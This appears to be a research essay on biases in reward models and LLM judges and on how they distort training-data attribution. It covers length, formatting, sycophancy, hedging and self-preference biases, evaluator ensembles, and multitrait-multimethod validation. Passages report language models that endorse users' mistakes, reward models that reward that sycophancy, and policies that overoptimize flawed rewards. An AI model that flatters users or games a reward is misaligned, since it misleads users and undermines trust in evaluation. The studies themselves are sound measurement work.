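The DeBERTa model showed the classic bias toward longer answers. It did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but it picked the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was longer. The four newer models did worse on padded answers, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. However, a fairly small model wrote the padding, so some of the drop may come from clumsy or mistaken additions.

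All five correlations are nevertheless positive. A reward model can give longer responses higher scores on the whole and still penalize padding. To see how, put the length $L$ of a response in place of $Q$ in the earlier formula for the score, and assume that the random error is unrelated to length. The slope of the score on length is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)} + b$$

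The first term on the right is the legitimate part. If a user asks whether a painkiller is safe with alcohol, two extra sentences improve the answer if they give the dose at which the risk begins, but not if they restate the question. If the trait rises by 0.4 for each unit of length and $b$ is −0.1, the slope is 0.3, which looks like a bias toward length even though the bias is against it.

A correlation between reward and length is a bias only to the extent that it remains when the useful content stays the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward model scores rise with length when the added text carries information, and that the relation flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. How much detail is useful also depends on who is asking and why. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the more verbose answer tended to be preferred in the Nectar dataset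 and rejected in PPE Best-of-K.

The relevant correlation for attribution is between reward and length among responses to the same prompt. A correlation across prompts also reflects that some prompts need longer answers, but constant differences between prompts cancel in attribution. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same prompt, the correlation averaged 0.10 in absolute value over the five reward models. If all of that were bias, $b$ would be about 0.1. In the earlier example, where the dialogues differed mostly in their effect on length, the attribution scores would then correlate 0.97 with the true ones instead of 0.62.

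This is reassuring only for evaluators like these. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a length bias in all except a Skywork model. Training data can also easily change response length. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the token that ends each example, so every example teaches it something about when to stop.

### Formatting, jargon and vagueness

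Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, altered five features one at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model exaggerate it in a response to each of 100 questions. The model then rewrote the exaggerated version to produce a baseline, so that both versions in a comparison were model rewrites. Four reward models and three LLM judges chose between the two versions, and three people judged each pair. Averaged over the features, the models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

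The reward models chose the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs. People also chose it in most pairs, and the models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed slightly more than half the time. A strong preference for a feature is therefore poor evidence of bias unless one knows how people judge the same pairs. These rates are fairly rough, since each feature had 100 pairs with three votes on each.

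These four reward models were trained on a 2024 dataset, and later ones are harder to mislead with style. RM-Bench tests this with right and wrong answers in plain and elaborate styles, and in its hard pairs the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the earlier Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters got 49.3% of these pairs right, while its successor, Skywork-Llama-8B, got 86.5%.

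Wang and colleagues measured the formatting biases that remain in the successor. Over a broad mixture of prompts, bold text raised the reward by 0.39 points, lists added almost nothing, and emoji lowered it by 2.2 points. On requests for how-to guides, lists added 2.3 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, leads of 0.39 and 2.3 points correspond to predicted preferences of 60% and 91%. Part of the effect on how-to guides is reasonable, because numbered steps are easier to follow, but $b$ still depends on the prompts. A developer who uses this reward model to compute attribution scores over how-to questions will rank list-heavy training examples higher than one who uses it over a broad mixture.

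### Agreement with the user

To measure deference, Fein and colleagues took questions for which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score, then added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer. With the remark added, Skywork-Qwen-8B favored the user's wrong answer in 24% of cases, Skywork-Llama-8B in 31%, AllenAI-Llama-8B in 58% and DeBERTa in 63%.

Some of this is instability. The DeBERTa model failed to favor the correct answer 40% of the time even when the user suggested it, so almost any change to the prompt may alter its choices. AllenAI-Llama-8B favored 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58% of wrong ones, which looks much more like deference to the user.

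Shapira and colleagues used full responses instead of short answers. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the correcting responses had the higher average on the rest. A training dialogue that makes a model more agreeable on every prompt would therefore raise the reward on some prompts and lower it on others, and its attribution score would be too high or too low depending on the mix of prompts.

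LLM judges appear to be more susceptible to flattery than reward models are. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, the judges chose the flattering version in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50% and reward models were close to the human rate. The test used questions expressing an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy, so it measures a preference for compliments more than a willingness to endorse false statements.

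Training can change how much a model agrees with users, but the size of the change depends on the model. Shapira and colleagues found more sycophancy in a model trained with PPO than in the instruction-tuned model they compared it with. By the $p(1-p)$ rule, however, training has little effect on agreement if the model is already confident enough to correct nearly every mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which optimizing a model to exploit either length bias or sycophancy alone also increased the other. Length and sycophancy can therefore be hard to separate in a ranking of training data, even when an experimenter can alter them separately in a response.

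### Expressed confidence

Fein and colleagues isolated the effect of confidence by adding the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an otherwise identical answer. A reward model that can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones can reasonably score a correct answer lower when it is hedged, but it should score a wrong answer higher.

In most cases, the reward models scored a wrong answer lower when it was hedged. On math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher than the plain one only 0.7% of the time. Across five models and four datasets, the hedged version won more than half the time only with AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers, where it won 63% of comparisons. Hedging the correct answer also made the reward models worse at distinguishing it from a plainly stated wrong answer. Their accuracy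 fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, ranging from 9 for DeBERTa to 31 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. For Skywork-Llama-8B on math, the hedged correct answer won only 26.5% of comparisons.

With such an evaluator, a training dialogue in which the assistant admits that it doesn't know could get a negative attribution score for helpfulness even if it made the model more useful. Hedging should be easy to teach, since it is often a stock phrase at the start of a reply. But the experiment used short answers and a single phrase, so it doesn't directly show that hedging is easy to teach or how large the penalty is in ordinary conversation.

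### The style of particular model families

A reward model may also favor text that resembles the output of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was under a given language model, compared with the median of nine others. Across ten language models, the correlation between this relative probability and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. The effect is weak, and the comparison does not control for quality. If one model family writes better answers, a good reward model should give higher scores to text in its style.

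The same problem affects studies of whether LLM judges favor their own output. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons can mix bias with real differences in quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw scores judges gave their own texts ranged from 1.09 points above those they gave others' texts (Kimi K2.6) to 0.90 points below (a small Qwen model), and the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls. Other recent studies still find some favoritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, adjusted for each judge's strictness and each response model's failure rate, and found that judges were modestly lenient toward models of their own family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical judges' rankings of their own answers with outside judges' rankings of the same answers. It found self-preference, which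 was about as strong when the judges did not know which model had written an answer.

The most useful experiment for attribution varied the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, and the three large models then judged these students against one another. With Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, a student's win rate under its own teacher was on average 23.6% higher than its mean win rate across the two judges. If that mean is 50%, the student wins about 62% of the time under its teacher and 38% under the other judge. Both judges graded the same responses, so differences in student quality cannot explain the gap. Between GPT-4o and Llama there was almost no gap, perhaps because those two judges favor similar responses.

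In a later run, rewriting the students' responses to neutralize their style reduced the gap for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%. Fine-tuning had evidently changed both features in ways that affected the judges' scores. The effect grew with the share of the training data that came from the teacher, and was much smaller (5.2%) when the teachers only labelled pairs of responses for DPO. If a training set mixes answers from several models, those written by the judge or closely related models will tend to rank too high. These judges date from 2024, and the modest leniency in *CAREBench* suggests that the effect may be smaller with current ones.

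### Biases in the labels and biases from elsewhere

Many of these biases start in the preference labels. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on 25 subsets of two human preference datasets. Each comparison was in 20 of the subsets and missing from 5, so they could measure how much a model's prediction depended on training on it. For comparisons outside their training data, the reward models relied on length, complexity and compliance with the request. When annotators had preferred a simpler answer, the models often got the comparison right only if they had been trained on it. In one dataset, with responses from 21 language models, the reward models also learned which language models' styles people tended to like. Verhoeven and colleagues caution that these are associations, but the results fit the idea that reward models turn a tendency in the labels into a general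 rule.

A reward model can learn a stronger preference for a feature than its training data shows. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data for Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had it. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred, averaged over the five features, was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

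A language model's preference labels can be biased toward a trait that its instructions discourage. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preference labels from Gemma, which had been given a set of written principles. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the principles explicitly discourage it.

Other biases probably don't appear in the labels. Annotators are unlikely to have preferred triple spaces, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some differences in the values that reward models favor to their base models.

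The origin of a bias affects which checks can find it. If annotators favor agreeable answers, a reward model that copies them will score well when a developer tests it against more of their labels. A bias inherited from the base model can show up as disagreement with annotators, but ranking the preference comparisons by influence, as Min and colleagues did, may not reveal its source, because the bias didn't come from those comparisons.

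## How far reward models disagree, and what their agreement shows

A developer who doesn't know which irrelevant features a reward model favors can still score the same responses with several reward models and compare the results. How far the developer can trust the scores on which the models agree depends on how often reward models make the same mistakes.

### Ten reward models and a public ranking

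Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared ten public reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on the benchmark RewardBench. They took a human ranking from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two Wikipedia topics, such as "bike lane" and "sliced bread", and choose the one they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among roughly 7,500 topics. The researchers had each reward model score every topic as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

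Kendall's tau measures agreement as the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between two reward models, tau averaged 0.55, which means they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. Between a reward model and the human ranking, tau ranged from 0.22 to 0.39 and averaged 0.29, which means they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way.

To see why this suggests shared error, suppose that the human ranking is the truth and that each reward model's score is the truth plus an error unrelated to the other models' errors. Two models would then have only the truth in common, so the correlation between them would equal the product of their correlations with the truth. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the tau of 0.29 between reward models and the human ranking corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.44, and the tau of 0.55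 between reward models corresponds to one of 0.76. Unrelated errors would give a correlation between models of only $0.44^2$, or 0.19, so the reward models must share something that the human ranking lacks.

Some of what reward models agree on looks like error. The human ranking put "Black people" at about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that training data meant to make models harmless mentions such groups disproportionately often in rejected responses, so reward models learn to give the names themselves lower scores.

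But the human ranking may also be a poor measure of what reward models are supposed to predict. The raters saw pictures and could ask for more context, whereas the reward models had only text. The website asked visitors for their personal preferences, the visitors were not a representative sample, and some topics appeared in only six comparisons.

By the same algebra, if the reward models shared no error, their correlation of 0.76 would mean that each one correlates 0.87 with the trait. The human ranking would then need to correlate only about 0.5 with the trait to produce the observed 0.44, which is plausible for a website's ranking of the greatest things ever. Shared error is still the more likely explanation for cases like the one above, but these two averages are not enough to determine how large it is overall.

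### Models trained on the same preferences

Public reward models differ in their training data, which could explain some of their disagreement. Other researchers have kept the preference data fixed.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. The 25 models in each set were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On helpfulness, the largest models averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

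Reward models with similar benchmark accuracy differed much more when choosing the best of 16 responses. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time, both for helpfulness and for summaries of Reddit posts. Models from other pretraining runs also gave the winning response a clearly lower score than the model that picked it, although many of these choices may have been between nearly equal responses. Disagreement grew when reinforcement learning optimized a language model against one of the reward models. Similar benchmark accuracy therefore does not make two reward models interchangeable as targets for attribution.

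Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report large differences among ten reward models trained on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. They scored the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench with all ten models and calculated the variance of the ten scores for each response. The average variance was above 4 in every part, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that scores 2 points higher than another is predicted to be preferred 88% of the time.

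The ten reward models that Banerjee and colleagues describe as independently trained share nearly all their parameters. The researchers trained one complete reward model based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, attached nine more output layers, froze everything else and trained only the ten output layers. All ten models compute their scores from the same 2,048 internal features and can differ only in how they weight them. If the frozen part fails to separate confidence from correctness, all ten must compute their scores from features with that flaw. The output layers were also trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread in scores may be left over from their random starting weights.

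The variances are also computed from raw scores, which have no common scale across models. A model that adds a constant to every score would create variance without real disagreement. Banerjee and colleagues showed that such constants can't explain all of the variance, because the gap between the preferred and the rejected response also varied across models. But that gap would also vary if one model's scores were twice another's, even though the two models would rank all responses identically. Doubling the evaluator's scores wouldn't change a ranking of training data either, because it would double every attribution score. To measure real disagreement, one could standardize each model's scores or count how often the models rank a pair of responses differently.

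*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports a cleaner comparison, in which reward models built on Llama (3 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) were trained on the same preference data with the same settings. The reward models then scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "ability", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friendship".

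With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Mitigating it took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method preserves the base model's ability to generate text.

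The difference already existed before any preference training. Asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama models gave more probability to "Freedom" and the Gemma models gave more to "Love". The experiment used mostly single words, so it's uncertain how much this inherited difference affects the scores of full-length answers. To the extent that it does, two reward models with the same base will tend to agree for a reason unrelated to the trait or the preference labels. All ten models in Christian and colleagues' study were built on Llama or Gemma.

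### What averaging can remove

If reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Suppose that $k$ evaluators all have error variance $\sigma^2$ and that the errors of any two have correlation $r$. One can then split each evaluator's error into a part common to all of them, with variance $r\sigma^2$, and a part of its own. Averaging leaves an error variance of

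$$r\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-r)\,\sigma^2}{k}$$

Adding evaluators shrinks only the second term. To express the result as a number of evaluators, one asks how many with unrelated errors would give the same variance:

$$k_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The statistician Leslie Kish developed this correction for surveys. People from the same neighborhood tend to give similar answers, so interviewing ten of them yields less information than interviewing ten people from different neighborhoods. Five evaluators with $r = 0.5$ count as $5/3$, or about 1.7, independent evaluators. A hundred count as 1.98, and the total can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2.

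Attribution scores are linear in the target, so averaging evaluators also averages the scores they give each training example. In the earlier example with three dialogues, averaging the evaluator that rewards length ($b = 0.5$) with the one that slightly penalizes it ($b = -0.1$) gives $b = 0.2$, and the scores of A, B and C become 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07. Dialogue A now correctly ranks first, but B still ranks above the more helpful C. If the two evaluators had $b = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$, averaging would give $b = 0.5$ and leave B first.

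The effective number of evaluators can also be different for attribution than for responses. Suppose half of each evaluator's error variance on responses comes from a shared length bias and half from its own quirk, so $r$ is 0.5. If the training examples differ twice as much in their effects on length as in their effects on each quirk, length contributes four times as much variance to the errors in the attribution scores as each quirk does. The correlation between evaluators' errors is then 0.8, and five evaluators count as 1.2 instead of 1.7. If the training examples hardly affected length, averaging would work better than we would expect from the responses.

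Averaging scores also requires a common scale. In Christian and colleagues' test of single-word answers, the score variance was below 0.001 for one reward model and about 12 for another. The second model would almost entirely determine a plain average of the two.

Some developers combine reward models' scores by taking the median or minimum instead of the average. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median and minimum are meaningless if each reward model has its own arbitrary zero point for a prompt, so they added a penalty during training to keep scores near zero. The median and minimum are also nonlinear, so the earlier split into trait and bias does not apply to them.

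Early experiments tested reward model ensembles as a defense against overoptimization, in which a language model keeps raising its reward while its real quality declines. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seed and used them to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. All three ways of combining the scores improved final quality over single reward models, by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging the scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement prevented it.

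This experiment measured quality by the score of a larger reward model, which had also supplied the training labels. It could therefore reveal mistakes in copying the labels but not bias in the labels.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a more mixed conclusion. Ensembles from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and both beat single reward models. But some faults survived in every ensemble because all its members shared them. Summaries became too short when the researchers optimized for factual consistency and too long when they optimized for summary quality. The assistant's answers fell into stock formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. If the members of an ensemble share a bias, optimization converges to the policy that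 is best for the biased average, no matter how well their separate errors cancel.

### How correlated the errors of newer evaluators are

Those reward models are small by current standards. Two studies from 2026 measured how correlated errors are across newer evaluators, but those evaluators were LLM judges rather than reward models trained on comparisons.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge's answer as an error if it differed from the most common label.

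The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual error rates but unrelated errors would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

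Many of these items are ambiguous, and some of the "errors" may be defensible minority readings. But ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 independent judges. On RewardBench, where the judges chose between two responses, they counted as 2.0.

Using models from different developers helped surprisingly little. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9.

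*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included newer models. One panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Another had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two different prompts. A mixed panel combined those five small models with six frontier models, including the three in the first panel. The table gives the panels' results on the same 400 RewardBench comparisons.

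| Panel in Hossain and colleagues | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Mixed | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges were by far the most accurate individually, but their errors were the most strongly correlated, so a second or third such judge adds little to the first. The panel of small models has a higher effective number of judges, but its members vote much less accurately. A high effective number is therefore no reason to prefer a panel, because it measures how much averaging can reduce the judges' error, not how large that error was to begin with.

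Mistakes in the benchmark could explain part of the 0.56. When a reference label is wrong, accurate judges all appear to make the same error. If three judges each disagree with 8% of the labels, and half of those disagreements come from wrong labels, their measured error correlation is about 0.48 even if their real errors are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels for the small models, and the correlation on the full set of comparisons changed only from 0.21 to 0.23. But those judges disagree with more than a third of the labels, so a few wrong labels affect their measured correlation much less than they would for judges that disagree with 8%.

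A low average correlation can also hide a group of judges that err on the same comparisons. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on selected comparisons where judges sensitive to response order already supported the rejected response. The majority was then wrong more often, yet the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The formula assumes that every pair of evaluators has the same error correlation, and it can mislead badly when the correlations differ.

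These figures don't transfer directly to reward models. Public reward models often share base models and preference data, so their errors are probably correlated, but the correlation could be higher or lower than it is for the judges. Measuring it requires responses with trusted labels for the trait. The correlation between scores is not enough, because evaluators also agree when they are both right.

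### What follows from disagreement and agreement

If two evaluators of the same trait prefer different responses, and one response really is better, one evaluator is wrong. So when they disagree on a share $d$ of comparisons, their error rates add up to at least $d$, and at least one of them has an error rate of at least $d/2$. The ten reward models in Christian and colleagues' study ordered about 22% of pairs of topics differently on average. If a correct order exists, their average error rate must be at least 11%.

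Agreement gives no corresponding maximum. Two copies of the same reward model never disagree, however often they are wrong.

The minimum depends on the evaluators having the same target, and human annotators often don't. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each comparison. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of comparisons in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers classified samples of these disagreements by hand and found that differences in taste or an unclear request contributed to more than 75% of them. The most common cause was length. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers have 53 and 356 words.

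A reward model could reflect such a split by giving the two answers similar scores, but those Zhang and colleagues tested usually didn't. A Skywork model with 27 billion parameters predicted an average preference of 84% for the response it favored when annotators agreed on a winner, and still 76% when most of them called the comparison a tie. Two reward models can therefore strongly favor different answers to the necklace question while each correctly predicts what its own annotators liked.

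Agreement is better evidence when the evaluators have little in common besides the trait. Two reward models with different base models and annotators meet this condition better than two that differ only in their seeds, but Kohli's results suggest that using models from different developers is not enough. Ratings from people who try to follow an answer's advice, or direct checks of its facts, are less likely than a second reward model to share the first one's errors.

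## Separating trait from evaluator with a multitrait-multimethod matrix

Agreement alone does not show whether two evaluators track the trait or share a bias. Personality psychologists faced the same problem with ratings and questionnaires. They addressed it by measuring several traits with each of several methods, then checking whether scores for the same trait correlated more strongly than scores from the same method.

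### The 1959 design

Campbell and Fiske set out this design in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because its scores depend on both. Suppose teachers rate their pupils for honesty and courtesy, and the two ratings correlate at 0.7. Honest children may be more courteous, or teachers may give the children they like high marks for everything. With only one method, nobody can tell these explanations apart. Adding classmates' ratings of honesty but not courtesy would not settle it, because teachers and classmates could be agreeing about who is likeable.

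The matrix holds the correlation between every pair of trait-method combinations. Its entries are of four kinds.

| Traits | Methods | Name in the 1959 paper | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Reliability diagonal | Teachers' honesty ratings, collected twice |
| Same | Different | Validity diagonal | Teachers' and classmates' honesty ratings |
| Different | Same | Heterotrait-monomethod triangle | Teachers' ratings of honesty and of courtesy |
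| Different | Different | Heterotrait-heteromethod triangle | Teachers' honesty ratings and classmates' courtesy ratings |

A monomethod block contains one method's reliabilities and the correlations between different traits measured by that method. A heteromethod block contains the correlations between two methods' scores, and its diagonal is the validity diagonal.

Campbell and Fiske proposed four criteria:

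1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
2. These same-trait correlations should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits under the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern throughout the matrix. If honesty is closer to courtesy than to ambition in the teachers' ratings, it should be so in the classmates' ratings too.

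The first criterion tests convergent validity, which is whether different instruments agree when they measure the same trait. The other three test discriminant validity, which is whether the instruments distinguish different traits.

Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the second criterion, even though it seems too obvious to need stating. In one dataset from 1934, classmates' ratings of schoolchildren for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. Scores for the same four traits on a word-association test correlated with the matching ratings at only 0.10 to 0.16. The association test's unreliability explains some of the shortfall, but three of the four traits still failed the criterion. A researcher with only the ratings might have concluded that these virtues go together in children.

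The matrix also shows how much a shared method adds to a correlation. In Campbell and Fiske's made-up example, two traits correlate at 0.51 when the same method measures both, and at 0.22 when a second method measures one of them. If the tests are about equally reliable, the difference of 0.29 reflects method variance.

### Summaries graded by GPT-4

Xiao and colleagues applied the design to text evaluators in 2023, using models that are now obsolete. They used 1,700 news summaries written by 17 summarization systems. Three experts had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. G-Eval, which prompts a language model to reason about a criterion and then give a grade, scored the summaries for the same four qualities. The table gives the correlations (Kendall's tau across the 17 systems) between the experts' ratings and the scores from G-Eval with GPT-4.

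| Experts' rating | G-Eval coherence | G-Eval consistency | G-Eval fluency | G-Eval relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | **0.65** | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | 0.62 | **0.72** | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.75 | 0.47 | **0.60** | 0.71 |
| Relevance | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | **0.76** |

G-Eval's coherence score correlated more strongly with the experts' fluency and relevance ratings (0.75 each) than with their coherence ratings (0.65). Its fluency score also correlated more strongly with the experts' relevance ratings than with their fluency ratings. Only consistency and relevance meet the second criterion, relevance by only 0.01, and only consistency meets the third. G-Eval's own coherence and relevance scores correlated at 0.90, so they were nearly the same measurement for ranking these systems.

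Individual correlations in this table are imprecise. Seventeen systems make 136 pairs, so reordering about seven pairs would move a correlation from 0.65 to 0.75. The averages are steadier: 0.68 for the same quality scored by different evaluators, 0.63 for different qualities scored by different evaluators, and 0.71 among G-Eval's own four scores. Measuring the same quality therefore adds about 0.05 to a baseline of 0.63, and using the same evaluator adds about 0.08. Most of the correlation remains even when both the quality and the evaluator differ. Perhaps the better systems wrote summaries that were better in every respect, or perhaps the experts and GPT-4 rewarded the same superficial features.

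The experts did not clearly separate the qualities either. A single expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as strongly as different experts' ratings of coherence did (0.69 to 0.81). When Xiao and colleagues fitted a model with one underlying factor per quality, the factors for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.86. G-Eval's poor discrimination between the two may partly reflect a real connection between them, or a tendency, shared with human raters, to rate them alike.

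*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of large method effect in newer models. The study ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, it tested what predicts that two benchmarks will rank models similarly. Agreement was much higher when both or neither used an LLM judge for scoring (a coefficient of 0.526), while having the same subject made no positive difference (−0.058). When scoring formats were divided more finely, the subject did matter, but only half as much as the format (0.138 against 0.275). The benchmarks were not designed to cross every trait with every method, so subject and format are still partly confounded.

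### Stable judges that miss the change

A correlation matrix shows which scores rise and fall together, but a researcher can also change the trait deliberately and see whether the evaluator's verdict changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for one trait, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits altered only the formatting, register or clause order, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed the claim itself, for example by extending it from one river basin to all basins or by deleting a "may". Three people labelled each original and its edited version without knowing which was which, and the researchers kept only the edits whose effect the majority confirmed.

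Seven judges, most of them small or cheap models, graded the claims on a scale. Chen and colleagues chose each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits and changed them on only 31.9% of the relevant ones, ranging from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The chosen cut-offs partly explain the high stability, and a judge that gave every claim the same verdict would score 100% for stability, so the low response to relevant edits is the more informative result.

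Insensitivity harms attribution in the same way as bias. The earlier error model assumed that the evaluator's score rises by one unit for each unit increase in the trait. If it rises by only $a$ units, the ranking of training examples depends on the ratio $b/a$. In the earlier example with a length bias of 0.1, setting $a = 0.3$ lowers the correlation between the attribution scores and the true ones from 0.97 to 0.77. The editing experiment counts changed verdicts and does not estimate $a$, so we can't use it to calculate how much less accurate attribution would be with these seven judges. It does show that developers need to test a judge's sensitivity to the trait as well as its bias before using it for attribution.

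### Training examples in place of people

In the psychological studies, the units are people, and a correlation shows whether those who score high on one measure also score high on another. For attribution, the units are training examples, the traits are behaviors of the trained model, such as accuracy and politeness, and the methods are evaluators. Each pair of a behavior and an evaluator produces a list of attribution scores, one per training example. Each cell of the matrix is the correlation between two of these lists.

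A matrix computed across individual responses, like the one for G-Eval on summarization systems, cannot replace one computed across training examples, because the evaluator can account for a much larger share of the variation across training examples than across responses.

Every evaluator must score at least two behaviors. An LLM judge can do so with a separate set of grading criteria for each. An ordinary reward model returns a single number, so it produces only one list, and its biases can't be separated from the trait. A developer could instead train two reward models from the same base, with labels from the same annotators, one for accuracy and one for politeness. The method would then be the combination of base model and annotators.

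A judge should also grade each behavior in a separate call. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) studied 12 LLM judges that graded school essays on several dimensions. When a judge gave all its sub-scores in a single call, they reflected a common impression of the essay, which educational researchers call a halo. Using separate calls halved the halo. The judges also differed in strictness by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, but this matters less for attribution because constant offsets cancel.

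### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses two LLM judges, each of which grades a model's responses for both accuracy and politeness. The developer computes attribution scores for 1,000 training dialogues from each of the four sets of grades, then repeats the procedure to obtain reliabilities. The resulting matrix is below, with the reliabilities in brackets.

| | Judge 1, accuracy | Judge 1, politeness | Judge 2, accuracy | Judge 2, politeness |
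|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, accuracy | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge 1, politeness | 0.50 | (0.90) | | |
| Judge 2, accuracy | 0.30 | 0 | (0.90) | |
| Judge 2, politeness | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | (0.90) |

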